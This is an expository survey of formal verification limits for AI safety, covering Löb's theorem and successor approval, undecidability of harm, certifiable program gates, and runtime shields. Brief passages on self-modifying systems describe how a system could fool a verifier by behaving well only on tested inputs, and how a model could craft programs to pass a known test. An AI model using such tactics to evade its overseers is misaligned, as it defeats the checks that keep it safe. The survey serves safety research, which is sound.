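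Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that the series C(0), C(1) and so on is the right way to represent consistency in PA, and that Con(PA) is too strong. But he also expresses "every member of the series is true" as one sentence of PA and proves it equivalent to Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the series unless its members are combined into one sentence.

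Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, leaves this dispute aside and works out how much selector proofs can do. Suppose that a calculation can settle each case of F. Then PA has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves this sentence:

if PA is consistent, then F(x) holds for all x.

If F is C, the sentence becomes the trivial truth that if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent. It is therefore unsurprising that a selector exists, though Artemov's selector involves more of an argument than this. Let PA⁺ be PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. The result also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA⁺ is consistent, because PA cannot prove that if PA is consistent, then PA⁺ is too.

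Gadsby also shows that using a second selector to produce proofs that the first one's output is correct adds nothing. And if all the derivations a selector returns use axioms from one finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves the general sentence. Selector proofs can prove more than ordinary ones only when harder cases need more and more axioms. One example is consistency, and another is Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormous but always eventually reach zero. PA has a selector proof that they reach zero, but it can't prove the general sentence.

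### Löb's theorem and approving a successor

The difference between each case and all cases has practical consequences when one reasoning system has to decide whether to trust another. Let T be a theory at least as strong as PA, and write Prov(X) for "T proves X". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a short statement of Löb's theorem:

If T proves "if Prov(X), then X", then T proves X.

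T can prove "if X is provable in T, then X" only if T already proves X. This result, Löb's theorem, follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves the conditional, and add "not X" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that X is not provable in T. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of X in T. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves X.

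In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to machines that build other machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their setup as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one serves a fixed goal. Suppose agent A wants to build agent B and then leave it to act alone. B will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. A doesn't know which actions B will consider, so A has to argue in general:

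1. B takes b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever B does is safe.

Step 2 has the form that Löb's theorem restricts. If A reasons in T and T proves step 2 for every b, then T proves that every b is safe, including the disastrous ones. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry calls the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle.

A can avoid this problem by giving B a weaker theory. An agent that reasons in PA⁺ can vouch for one that reasons in PA, at least for safety claims that a calculation would refute if they were false. But then each generation must reason in a weaker theory than the one before, and an agent that reasons in PA can't approve a successor that also reasons in PA.

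### Checking each proof on arrival

Suppose instead that B must send A its proof p that b is safe, and must wait for approval before acting. A no longer needs step 2 for every possible action. It needs only this:

If p is a derivation of "b is safe", then b is safe.

Gödel noticed that, for any particular p and b, T proves the sentence "if p is a derivation in T that b is safe, then b is safe." If p is such a derivation, then T proves that b is safe, and the sentence follows. If p isn't, T can confirm this by calculation, and the sentence is true because its condition fails. In practice, A checks p and, if p is valid, has a proof that b is safe, just as if A had found the proof itself.

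A has to see the actual proof that b is safe. B might instead send only a derivation of "T proves that b is safe", and Gadsby shows that PA can't verify that it can always get from such a derivation to the conclusion that b is safe.

Checking each action as it is proposed also has drawbacks. The original system, A, must keep running, be able to block its successor, B, and check a proof for every action while B waits. If B reacts to events faster than A can check, the arrangement fails or slows B down. A also can never be shut down, although replacing it was much of the reason for building B.

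*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, recommends a similar arrangement. It distinguishes approving a second agent's judgement about one action from giving that agent general permission to act. If the second agent may think but not act, the problem reduces to one the paper can already solve. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits, such as the part that checks proofs.

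Other replies are meant to keep advance approval. According to the same paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when Löb's theorem applies to them, and offers two replacements that don't.

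Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that approves a successor on these grounds accepts some chance of being wrong, so its approval is closer to a statistical claim than to a universal one.

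*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions whether the problem matters, since AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning and not from logic. It also argues that a proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The second argument still holds, but the first is somewhat weaker because learned systems now also write formal proofs that Lean can check. Requiring a proof before accepting each output is now realistic in mathematics, though not yet in most other work.

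### Where a trained model is unlike arithmetic

A trained model differs from Peano arithmetic (PA) in ways that matter more for safety than Gödel's theorem does. Artemov's 2026 survey concludes that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI systems, making safety a matter of engineering. That may be right about formal systems, but trained models raise these other issues.

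**Evidence.** Every theorem of PA has a derivation by definition, but a model's answer usually comes with nothing that a checker could test. The toy dosing model from the first section, for example, returns "2 units" without a reason. The Self-Proving models of Amit and colleagues are a partial exception. The best of them is like a selector that works 96% of the time and has no verifier. Seshia and colleagues suggest that learned systems should explain their predictions, which would make the systems easier to describe mathematically. But an explanation is much weaker evidence than a derivation unless a sound checker can test it.

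A more basic difference is that the general claim is often false for a trained model, whereas in arithmetic almost everyone believes it is true and the only question is which system can prove it. The claim is false for the toy, so no selector for the toy can exist.

The consistency argument for Peano arithmetic works because there are only a few rules. We can show that each rule preserves truth, and by induction the result covers derivations of any length. A network also follows rules at every node, but they don't preserve anything like safety, because a step such as multiplying a number by 0.02 is neither safe nor unsafe. In the toy example, the positive weight at least guarantees that the dose never falls as glucose rises. A network with millions of positive and negative weights seldom has such a simple pattern, and nobody chose the weights to give it one.

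In 2017, Seshia and colleagues listed nonlinear components, random behaviour and thousands of parameters as obstacles to proving a neural network safe, even after training has stopped. Large language models now have billions of parameters. Seshia and colleagues proposed replacing the network with a simpler mathematical abstraction that existing tools can handle, and including any uncertainty about the network's answers in the description of the whole system.

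A fixed network with finitely many possible inputs is in one respect easier to verify than Peano arithmetic (PA), which has infinitely many derivations. In principle, someone could run the network on every input, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's theorem, a related result about programs in general, rules this out. But most networks have too many possible inputs to run them all.

A proof checker compares strings of symbols without interpreting them, but whether a dose is safe depends on the patient. Seshia and colleagues question how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they suspect that nobody can write a specification for some tasks. They propose specifying the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state exactly without mentioning the network.

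Proving such a specification requires a description of everything the car might meet. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If the description allows too many behaviours, the verification tool reports many failures that could never occur. (A later section covers world models, which try to supply such descriptions.) Seshia and colleagues suggest finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee safety, and monitoring them while the system runs. For an insulin pump, one assumption might be that the sensor is accurate to within 15 milligrams per decilitre, which a finger-prick test could check. The proof then covers all cases where the assumptions hold, and the overseer checks case by case whether they do.

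Logicians also have to check that a formal definition means what they intend. Grobner gives the example of redefining "provable" as "provable and different from 0 = 1". With this definition, even a very weak theory proves that 0 = 1 is not provable, but this does not show whether the theory is consistent. A safety specification could fail in the same way if it counted a dose as unsafe only when the pump's own software flagged it.

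Peano arithmetic's axioms stay the same, and even if someone adds an axiom, every old derivation remains valid. But retraining a model can change any answer it used to give. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow for future changes in the model or be repeated as the model changes.

A model's surroundings can change even if its weights don't. Suppose a clinic refills a pump with insulin five times as concentrated and nobody updates the settings. An output of 5 units now delivers 25. Similarly, a language model's command to delete files does no harm in a chat window, but it may do a lot of harm once someone connects the model to a command line. A gate that checks each output doesn't protect against this, because its specification may no longer describe what is safe.

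People chose the axioms of Peano arithmetic because they could see that each was true, but nobody chooses a network's weights this way. Seshia and colleagues would like to design learned systems to meet a specification from the start, by choosing the training data and the network's structure with that specification in mind. They also call for faster tools that can measure how robust a system is, since most existing tools give only a yes or a no. When they wrote, there was no theory of how to combine guarantees about learned and ordinary components into a guarantee about the whole system.

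### What carries over

The argument for checking cases one at a time applies fully to trained models. The selector for PA also shows that the reasons can differ from case to case, so an overseer can have a good reason to accept each output without having one reason that covers them all. For example, a checker for computer programs might accept one program because it contains no loops and another because it comes with a proof that its loops end.

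Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't explain why it is hard to prove a model safe. The theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, and an overseer who studies a network from outside can use any convenient theory. Set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But no theory, however strong, can soundly prove that a model is safe on every input if the model is unsafe on some.

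Trained models also have no counterpart to the verifier, which in arithmetic guarantees that the selector will return a proof for every derivation it is given. An overseer who uses a gate to check a trained model's outputs has no guarantee that the next output will come with acceptable evidence.

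## What undecidability does and does not rule out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved a limit on what programs can determine about other programs, and several papers infer from it that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. But his theorem is about methods that must work for every program, while an overseer usually has to judge only one model or one output. Whether the inference holds depends on what that output is.

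### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to predict, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A problem is *decidable* if a single program answers every instance correctly and always finishes. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable.

Suppose some program D solved the halting problem. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D predicts halting, and stops if D predicts looping. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about that run and can't be a solution.

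The halting problem is undecidable, but we can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow, and there is no general method for proving that it never will.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem in terms of semantic properties, which depend on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. Every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. "Proposes more than 5 units for some glucose reading" is such a property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic, because two programs can behave identically and differ in length.

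The proof reduces the halting problem to any such question. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and, if that finishes, proposes 6 units whatever the reading. The new program proposes more than 5 units if and only if M halts on w. Anyone who could always answer the question about doses could therefore solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

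*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this construction to AI. It defines a function Harm(R, D), which should return "true" if running program R on input D harms humans, and assumes that R's language contains an explicit operation that harms people in a finite time. A program called HaltHarm runs a machine T on an input I and then performs the harmful operation. T alone can't hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a program that computed Harm correctly for every R and D would solve the halting problem.

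The proof shows that no single method gives the right answer for every R and D, which leaves open whether someone can find the right answer in a particular case. For one program and one input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and sometimes a short proof shows this. For example, if R contains no harmful operation and no way to create one, a reader can tell that it is harmless without running it.

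Alfonseca and colleagues bring the result closer to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. One fixed R then raises infinitely many questions, one for each D, and no method answers them all. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, similarly argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. But an ordinary Python interpreter meets the same condition, if we ignore its limited memory. Although no method can tell, for every script, whether the interpreter will ever delete a file while running it, people can still be certain that it won't when the script only adds two numbers.

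To show how hard such questions get, Alfonseca and colleagues describe *busy beavers*, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024, volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the whole five-state class with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that no five-state program that halts runs for longer. The general halting problem is still undecidable, but the volunteers could solve this part of it with enough work on particular cases.

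### Admitting fewer programs

An overseer doesn't have to accept every program. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine under such restrictions couldn't help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right about usefulness, but that claim is separate from their theorem. It is also weaker where an overseer can restrict the output instead of the machine. For example, a model may search for a proof by any method, and Lean can still check the proof it finds.

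Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but stress that it concerns an *arbitrary* AI. They propose starting from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and building systems only by combining them in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems guaranteed to have the property, though many safe systems are not among them.

The approach works well for halting. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. The approach also works for some simple limits on outputs. For example, a final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 keeps every output between 0 and 1. But Melo and colleagues don't offer components that preserve more complex safety properties when combined,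 and the operations inside a network don't preserve them either.

If a model always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, any question about its outputs is decidable as long as the specification is computable. Trying all 2ᴸ inputs would answer the question, but Melo and colleagues call this intractable. Even for 80-bit inputs, or ten characters of text, a computer that tried 10¹⁸ inputs a second would need two weeks.

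Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a gate, in which a judge function checks each output and the system replaces any rejected output with a stock one that the judge approves. This works for any model that halts, as long as an acceptable stock output exists for every input. For the insulin specification, a dose of zero is always acceptable. They say the hardest part in practice is defining the judge.

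Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cap the number of pieces. An agent adds a second loop by calling the model repeatedly and feeding the results of each action into the next call. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that the combined system may never halt even if each call does, and that a judge defined for one call doesn't cover the whole run. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would like the agent to have few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

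All this makes the safety question answerable in principle, but Melo and colleagues are clear that the answer may still be that the system is unsafe. For example, an agent that always stops within a minute can do a lot of damage before it stops.

### When the output is itself a program

A proposed dose is a number, and comparing it with 5 takes one step. Language models now also write programs and plans for other software to carry out. To judge a program y by what it will do, an overseer has to establish something like this:

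for all t, y does not perform a forbidden operation at step t.

This is a claim about one output on one input, so it is pointwise in the sense used so far. But it also contains a "for all", and y may run for any number of steps. Checking a single output is therefore undecidable in general, even if the overseer no longer tries to prove anything about the model.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which the forbidden operation is opening a safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 up and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if he was right, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program is a few lines long and anybody can read it. Computers have checked all even numbers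 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the program will pass any test of reasonable length, but passing doesn't show that it will never open the safe.

A new proof can settle whether a program of this kind is safe. A weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture requires only that each of the two numbers being added have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one, and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved this weaker form in September 2026, and the proof passed a check in Lean, as 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported. A program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to the weaker form is therefore now provably safe.

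The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a more dramatic case. Mathematicians can restate it as a claim about every whole number, which a program can test one number at a time, so here too a program can be written that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. A gatekeeper who had no grounds to certify the Riemann program at the start of that month had grounds by the end, although the program had not changed.

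### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle works out in general which requirements on programs a gatekeeper can check. The gatekeeper sees a program's code and may take as long as it needs. It has one rulebook for programs it permits and one for programs it forbids, and every verdict must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Call a set of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts any other, though it may run forever on the others. Such a rulebook can cover exactly the programs in a set if and only if the set is confirmable.

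| Requirement | All violations confirmable? | All compliant programs confirmable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

The first row follows from the halting problem. If a program opens the safe at step 500, the number 500 is a certificate, since anyone can run the program for 500 steps and check. Compliance has no comparable certificate in general. Alfonseca and colleagues used a program that runs M on w and opens the safe if that run halts. This program complies exactly when M runs forever on w, and no procedure can confirm that in every case where it is true.

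Confidentiality is harder to check because it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. If one run publishes 0 where the other publishes 1, the secret has leaked. But if one run has published a number and the other has published nothing, the second may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may only be slow. For a related reason, observing a run can neither confirm nor refute responsiveness, the requirement that every request is eventually answered. An answer to one request does not show that the next will be answered, and a request that is still unanswered may be answered later.

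Pérez-Acle proves that these are instances of one rule. A requirement about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some finite record of what the program has done shows that the requirement is met, whatever the program does later, and a machine can list all such records. A finite record can show that a program opened the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules for agents to require a visible act where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. That makes the rule checkable, but it helps only if the act is relevant to safety.

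For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that the rulebook can't certify and that is longer than the rulebook's checker by only a fixed amount. The program searches for a certificate that it is safe and, if it finds one, opens the safe. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the certificate would be false. A sound rulebook allows no false certificates, so the search never succeeds and the program never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, whose code was 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

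Someone who trusts the rulebook can follow this argument, conclude that the program is safe, and add the program to the list by hand. The enlarged rulebook then omits another safe program. Similarly, adding Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic gives a stronger theory that still can't prove its own consistency.

### A time limit and its cost

If a program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect, and see what it does. Every requirement in the table is then decidable. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot always reach the same verdict faster by reading the code instead.

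The argument is close to Turing's. A program can run the checker on its own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict arrives at least a few steps before the limit of T steps, it is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program. The program can be short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

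Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the full T steps was right every time about the program written against it. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation. A fast checker can avoid such errors only by sometimes declining to give a verdict.

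A simulation that takes about T steps is often acceptable, because the overseer is going to run the program anyway and a trial run roughly doubles the work. Simulation becomes impractical when T is the number of steps that a computer could take before repeating a state. A program with 100 bits of memory can pass through more than 10³⁰ different states, so simulation may not answer questions about its behaviour in any useful time, even though those questions are decidable.

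Pérez-Acle's safety requirement concerns a program's behaviour on one fixed input, so it leaves out another limitation of trial runs. A program that an AI agent writes may read web pages or sensors as it runs. A trial run in a sandbox shows what the program does with the inputs it receives there, but the inputs in real use may differ.

### Lists that a gate can use

A gate doesn't need to sort all programs correctly. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the programs that the gate is obliged to admit, perhaps because a business depends on them. The gate needs a set A that it can check and that lies between the two:

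O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gate must admit every program in O and none outside P, and it may do anything with the rest. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some decidable set A contains every program in O and none outside P. If the gate may keep a program waiting indefinitely, a confirmable A is enough. If the gate must admit every program that never opens the safe, then O = P and no such A exists.

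A simple choice of A is the set of programs whose code contains no forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines this set excludes, using all possible machines with three, four and five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. The set included no unsafe machines. It included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, since larger machines more often contain a forbidden operation that they never reach.

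Linux's eBPF facility lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A verifier examines each program first and rejects any it can't show to be safe, including some that are safe. With proof-carrying code, the program's author would have to supply a proof, whereas the eBPF verifier has to establish safety itself. Programmers rewrite rejected code until it passes, so the restriction more often means extra work for them than giving up a feature. However, the verifier is a large program, and researchers have more than once found bugs in it that let unsafe code through.

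Ethereum, a network of computers that runs programs attached to financial transactions, limits how long each program can run, so no one has to predict whether it will halt. Each operation uses up some *gas*, which the sender pays for. If a transaction runs out of gas, it stops and the network undoes its changes. But the limit doesn't make a transaction safe, because a faulty program can send someone's money to a thief before the gas runs out.

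### How rare are the hard cases?

The undecidability proofs use programs constructed to defeat a checker. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. At length 24, the share missed fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across the whole sample, the test missed two unsafe programs with 64 steps and none with 128 or more.

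For confidentiality, some errors remained however long the test ran, with up to 0.37% of compliant programs wrongly rejected. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs at two of the longer test lengths and found that each published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

A 128-step test can miss unsafe programs. A program that counts down from 63 and then opens the safe first does so at step 129, and a larger starting number delays it further. The random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7 directly, so long countdowns were rare among them. Useful software, by contrast, often works through a large file before it writes anything. The error counts also leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't settle, which are probably among the harder ones. And a model could choose instructions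 specifically to get a harmful program past a known test, rather than at random. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how deployed agents behave.

### Complexity and single outputs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a different argument for checking outputs one at a time. An instance x combines an input, an output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A list of a million zeros has low complexity, while a list of a million coin-toss results almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

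Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory T whose proofs a machine can list, and for all large enough n, T proves no statement of this form:

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose T did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through T's proofs until it found a proof that K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program's length grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

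Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances of high complexity, and that systems should therefore attach a proof to each instance. This doesn't follow. Hasan's proof uses only the second half of the statement, K(x) > n, and Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a theory can't prove such claims for large n. Joining such a claim to P(x) makes the whole statement unprovable, whatever P is, which leaves open whether T can prove P(x) alone.

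For example, let P(x) be "x has an even length". This P meets Hasan's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful, since every string of even length complies. Some of these strings are as complex as we like, and T can't prove that they are, but it can prove that each has an even length by counting its symbols. The verifier therefore certifies every compliant instance, which contradicts the conclusion. The same holds for the insulin specification, which only requires a theory to compare numbers, and for any other policy that a program can decide.

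Hasan's conclusion is true of some policies. If the output is a program and the policy is that it never opens the safe, no sound verifier can certify every compliant instance, because of the halting problem rather than complexity. The proposed remedy doesn't help with the compliant instances the verifier misses, because P(x) already concerns a single instance, and if T doesn't prove P(x), there is no proof in T to attach.

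### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe. Replying to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an enormous amount of computation, but argues that safety across all finite hardware is undecidable. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic (the standard language of "for all" and "there is") that hold in every finite structure.

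Trakhtenbrot's theorem, too, rules out only a method that works for all statements. A particular statement about every finite structure can have an easy proof. Suppose that some tasks in a finite list must come before others, and that no task has to come before itself, even indirectly. Then at least one task can go first. If you start at any task and keep moving to one that must come earlier, you never return to the same task, so you eventually reach one with nothing before it. This short proof covers lists of every size. The theorem doesn't determine whether an overseer who wants one safety property on all hardware will find such a proof.

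The other main part concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem. But Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

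An example shows that this is too strong. Suppose programs propose insulin doses in whole units, and a program is safe if it always answers and never proposes more than 5. The rule raises each dose a program proposes by one unit, except that 4 becomes 0. This rule meets the assumption because it turns a safe program that always proposes 5 into an unsafe one that always proposes 6. But if the first program always proposes 0, its successors propose 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on. Each behaves differently from the one before, and clearly none ever proposes more than 4.

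Without such an argument, the overseer can check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita includes this among the practical options but notes that the system has to stop and wait for the check, or the new version acts for a while without approval. Waiting is easy for a medical device that changes once a month, but it would be much harder for a system that rewrites itself every second.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can fool any verifier that sees its behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, just as reading the rule was enough in the example of the doses. It also doesn't apply to a gate, which checks the output for each input it receives.

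## When safety depends on more than one output

A system can do harm over several steps if the specification applies to each output separately, even behind a gate with a sound checker. The insulin specification from the first section allows any dose up to 5 units as long as glucose is at least 70. At a steady reading of 350, the toy model proposes 5 units every five minutes, or 60 units in an hour, and every dose passes. Insulin keeps working for hours, so by the time glucose falls below 70 and the gate blocks further doses, the patient already has far too much in their body, and no later output can remove it.

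### Room to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A learned driving model issues one command a second, and a checker accepts any command that causes no collision during that second. When the car is 50 metres from a parked lorry, with clear road between them, the model commands it to hold its speed. The checker accepts this because the car will travel only 20 metres in the next second. That leaves 30 metres, and even at full braking the car then hits the lorry at 10 metres per second.

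A better checker tests for an invariant, a condition that every permitted step preserves. Write D for the clear distance ahead and v for the speed. The invariant is

D ≥ v²/10

The checker works out what D and v will be at the end of the second and rejects the command if the condition would fail. At 50 metres, it therefore rejects the command to hold speed, and the car brakes and stops with 10 metres to spare. It would have accepted the same command at 65 metres, because the 45 metres left after that second would be enough to stop in.

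Three facts together show that the car never hits the lorry:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Every accepted command leaves it true.
3. Whenever it is true, full braking keeps it true.

The checker establishes fact 2 one command at a time. Fact 3 needs a proof in advance, because it covers every speed and distance at which the car might have to brake. In the first second of full braking from 20 metres per second, the car slows to 15 and covers 17.5 metres. Its stopping distance also falls by 17.5 metres, from 40 to 22.5. The two amounts match at every speed, so a car that has enough room when it starts braking has enough room until it stops.

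Fact 3 is a universal claim about the brakes and the road, and it doesn't mention the model. The overseer can therefore swap the model without redoing the proof, but must redo it if the tyres change. If the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 50 metres to stop and the invariant is wrong. The invariant is also wrong if the lorry rolls towards the car.

The fallback has to remain safe for as long as the system may need it. A stopped car can usually stay where it is. A pump can withhold insulin only for a short time, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stay alive. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping.

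A command can also be physically safe but prevent the system from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks commands against the whole journey by testing whether each one leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

### Simplex

Engineers used this arrangement long before cars had large neural networks. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. It pairs a high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simple, carefully verified one. A switch gives control to the simple controller when the other one brings the system close to danger.

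The position of the switch matters most. The designer marks out a safe region, which for the car is every state in which it hasn't hit anything. Within that region is the *recovery region*, the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. For the car, these are the states where D ≥ v²/10. The switch has to act at the edge of the recovery region, because at the edge of the safe region it is too late. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite the Boeing 777 as an example of this two-controller design. It runs a complex controller and uses a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, to keep the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

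A recovery region computed at design time has to allow for the worst conditions, so the switch often acts earlier than necessary. Computing the region during operation uses present conditions but takes processing power that a small device may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) seeks a compromise by using several backup controllers whose recovery regions cover different states. Together, these regions cover more states than any one alone, so the learned controller can stay in control longer. In the paper's test, the safety limit was a sideways deviation of 1 metre from the planned path, and the backups took over only on the last critical curve.

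Simplex remains a standard choice for learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to testing and design-time proof where complete verification is still infeasible.

### Shields

One line of algebra gives the car's invariant. A *shield* is a gate whose invariant is found by computation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for systems that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards. Without a shield, these systems would have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

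The computation treats safety as a game in which, each turn, the environment picks an observation and the system picks an action. A state is *winning* if the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The computation finds the winning states by starting with all the safe ones, deleting each state from which the environment can force the system out of the set, and repeating until there are none left to delete. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

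In one example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw 0 to 1, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would not cause an immediate overflow, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws any. The game used to compute the shield for this small example has 602 states.

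A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training because the learner may not have learned to avoid unsafe ones. This is especially likely if the training program credits an unsafe action with the reward that its safe replacement earned.

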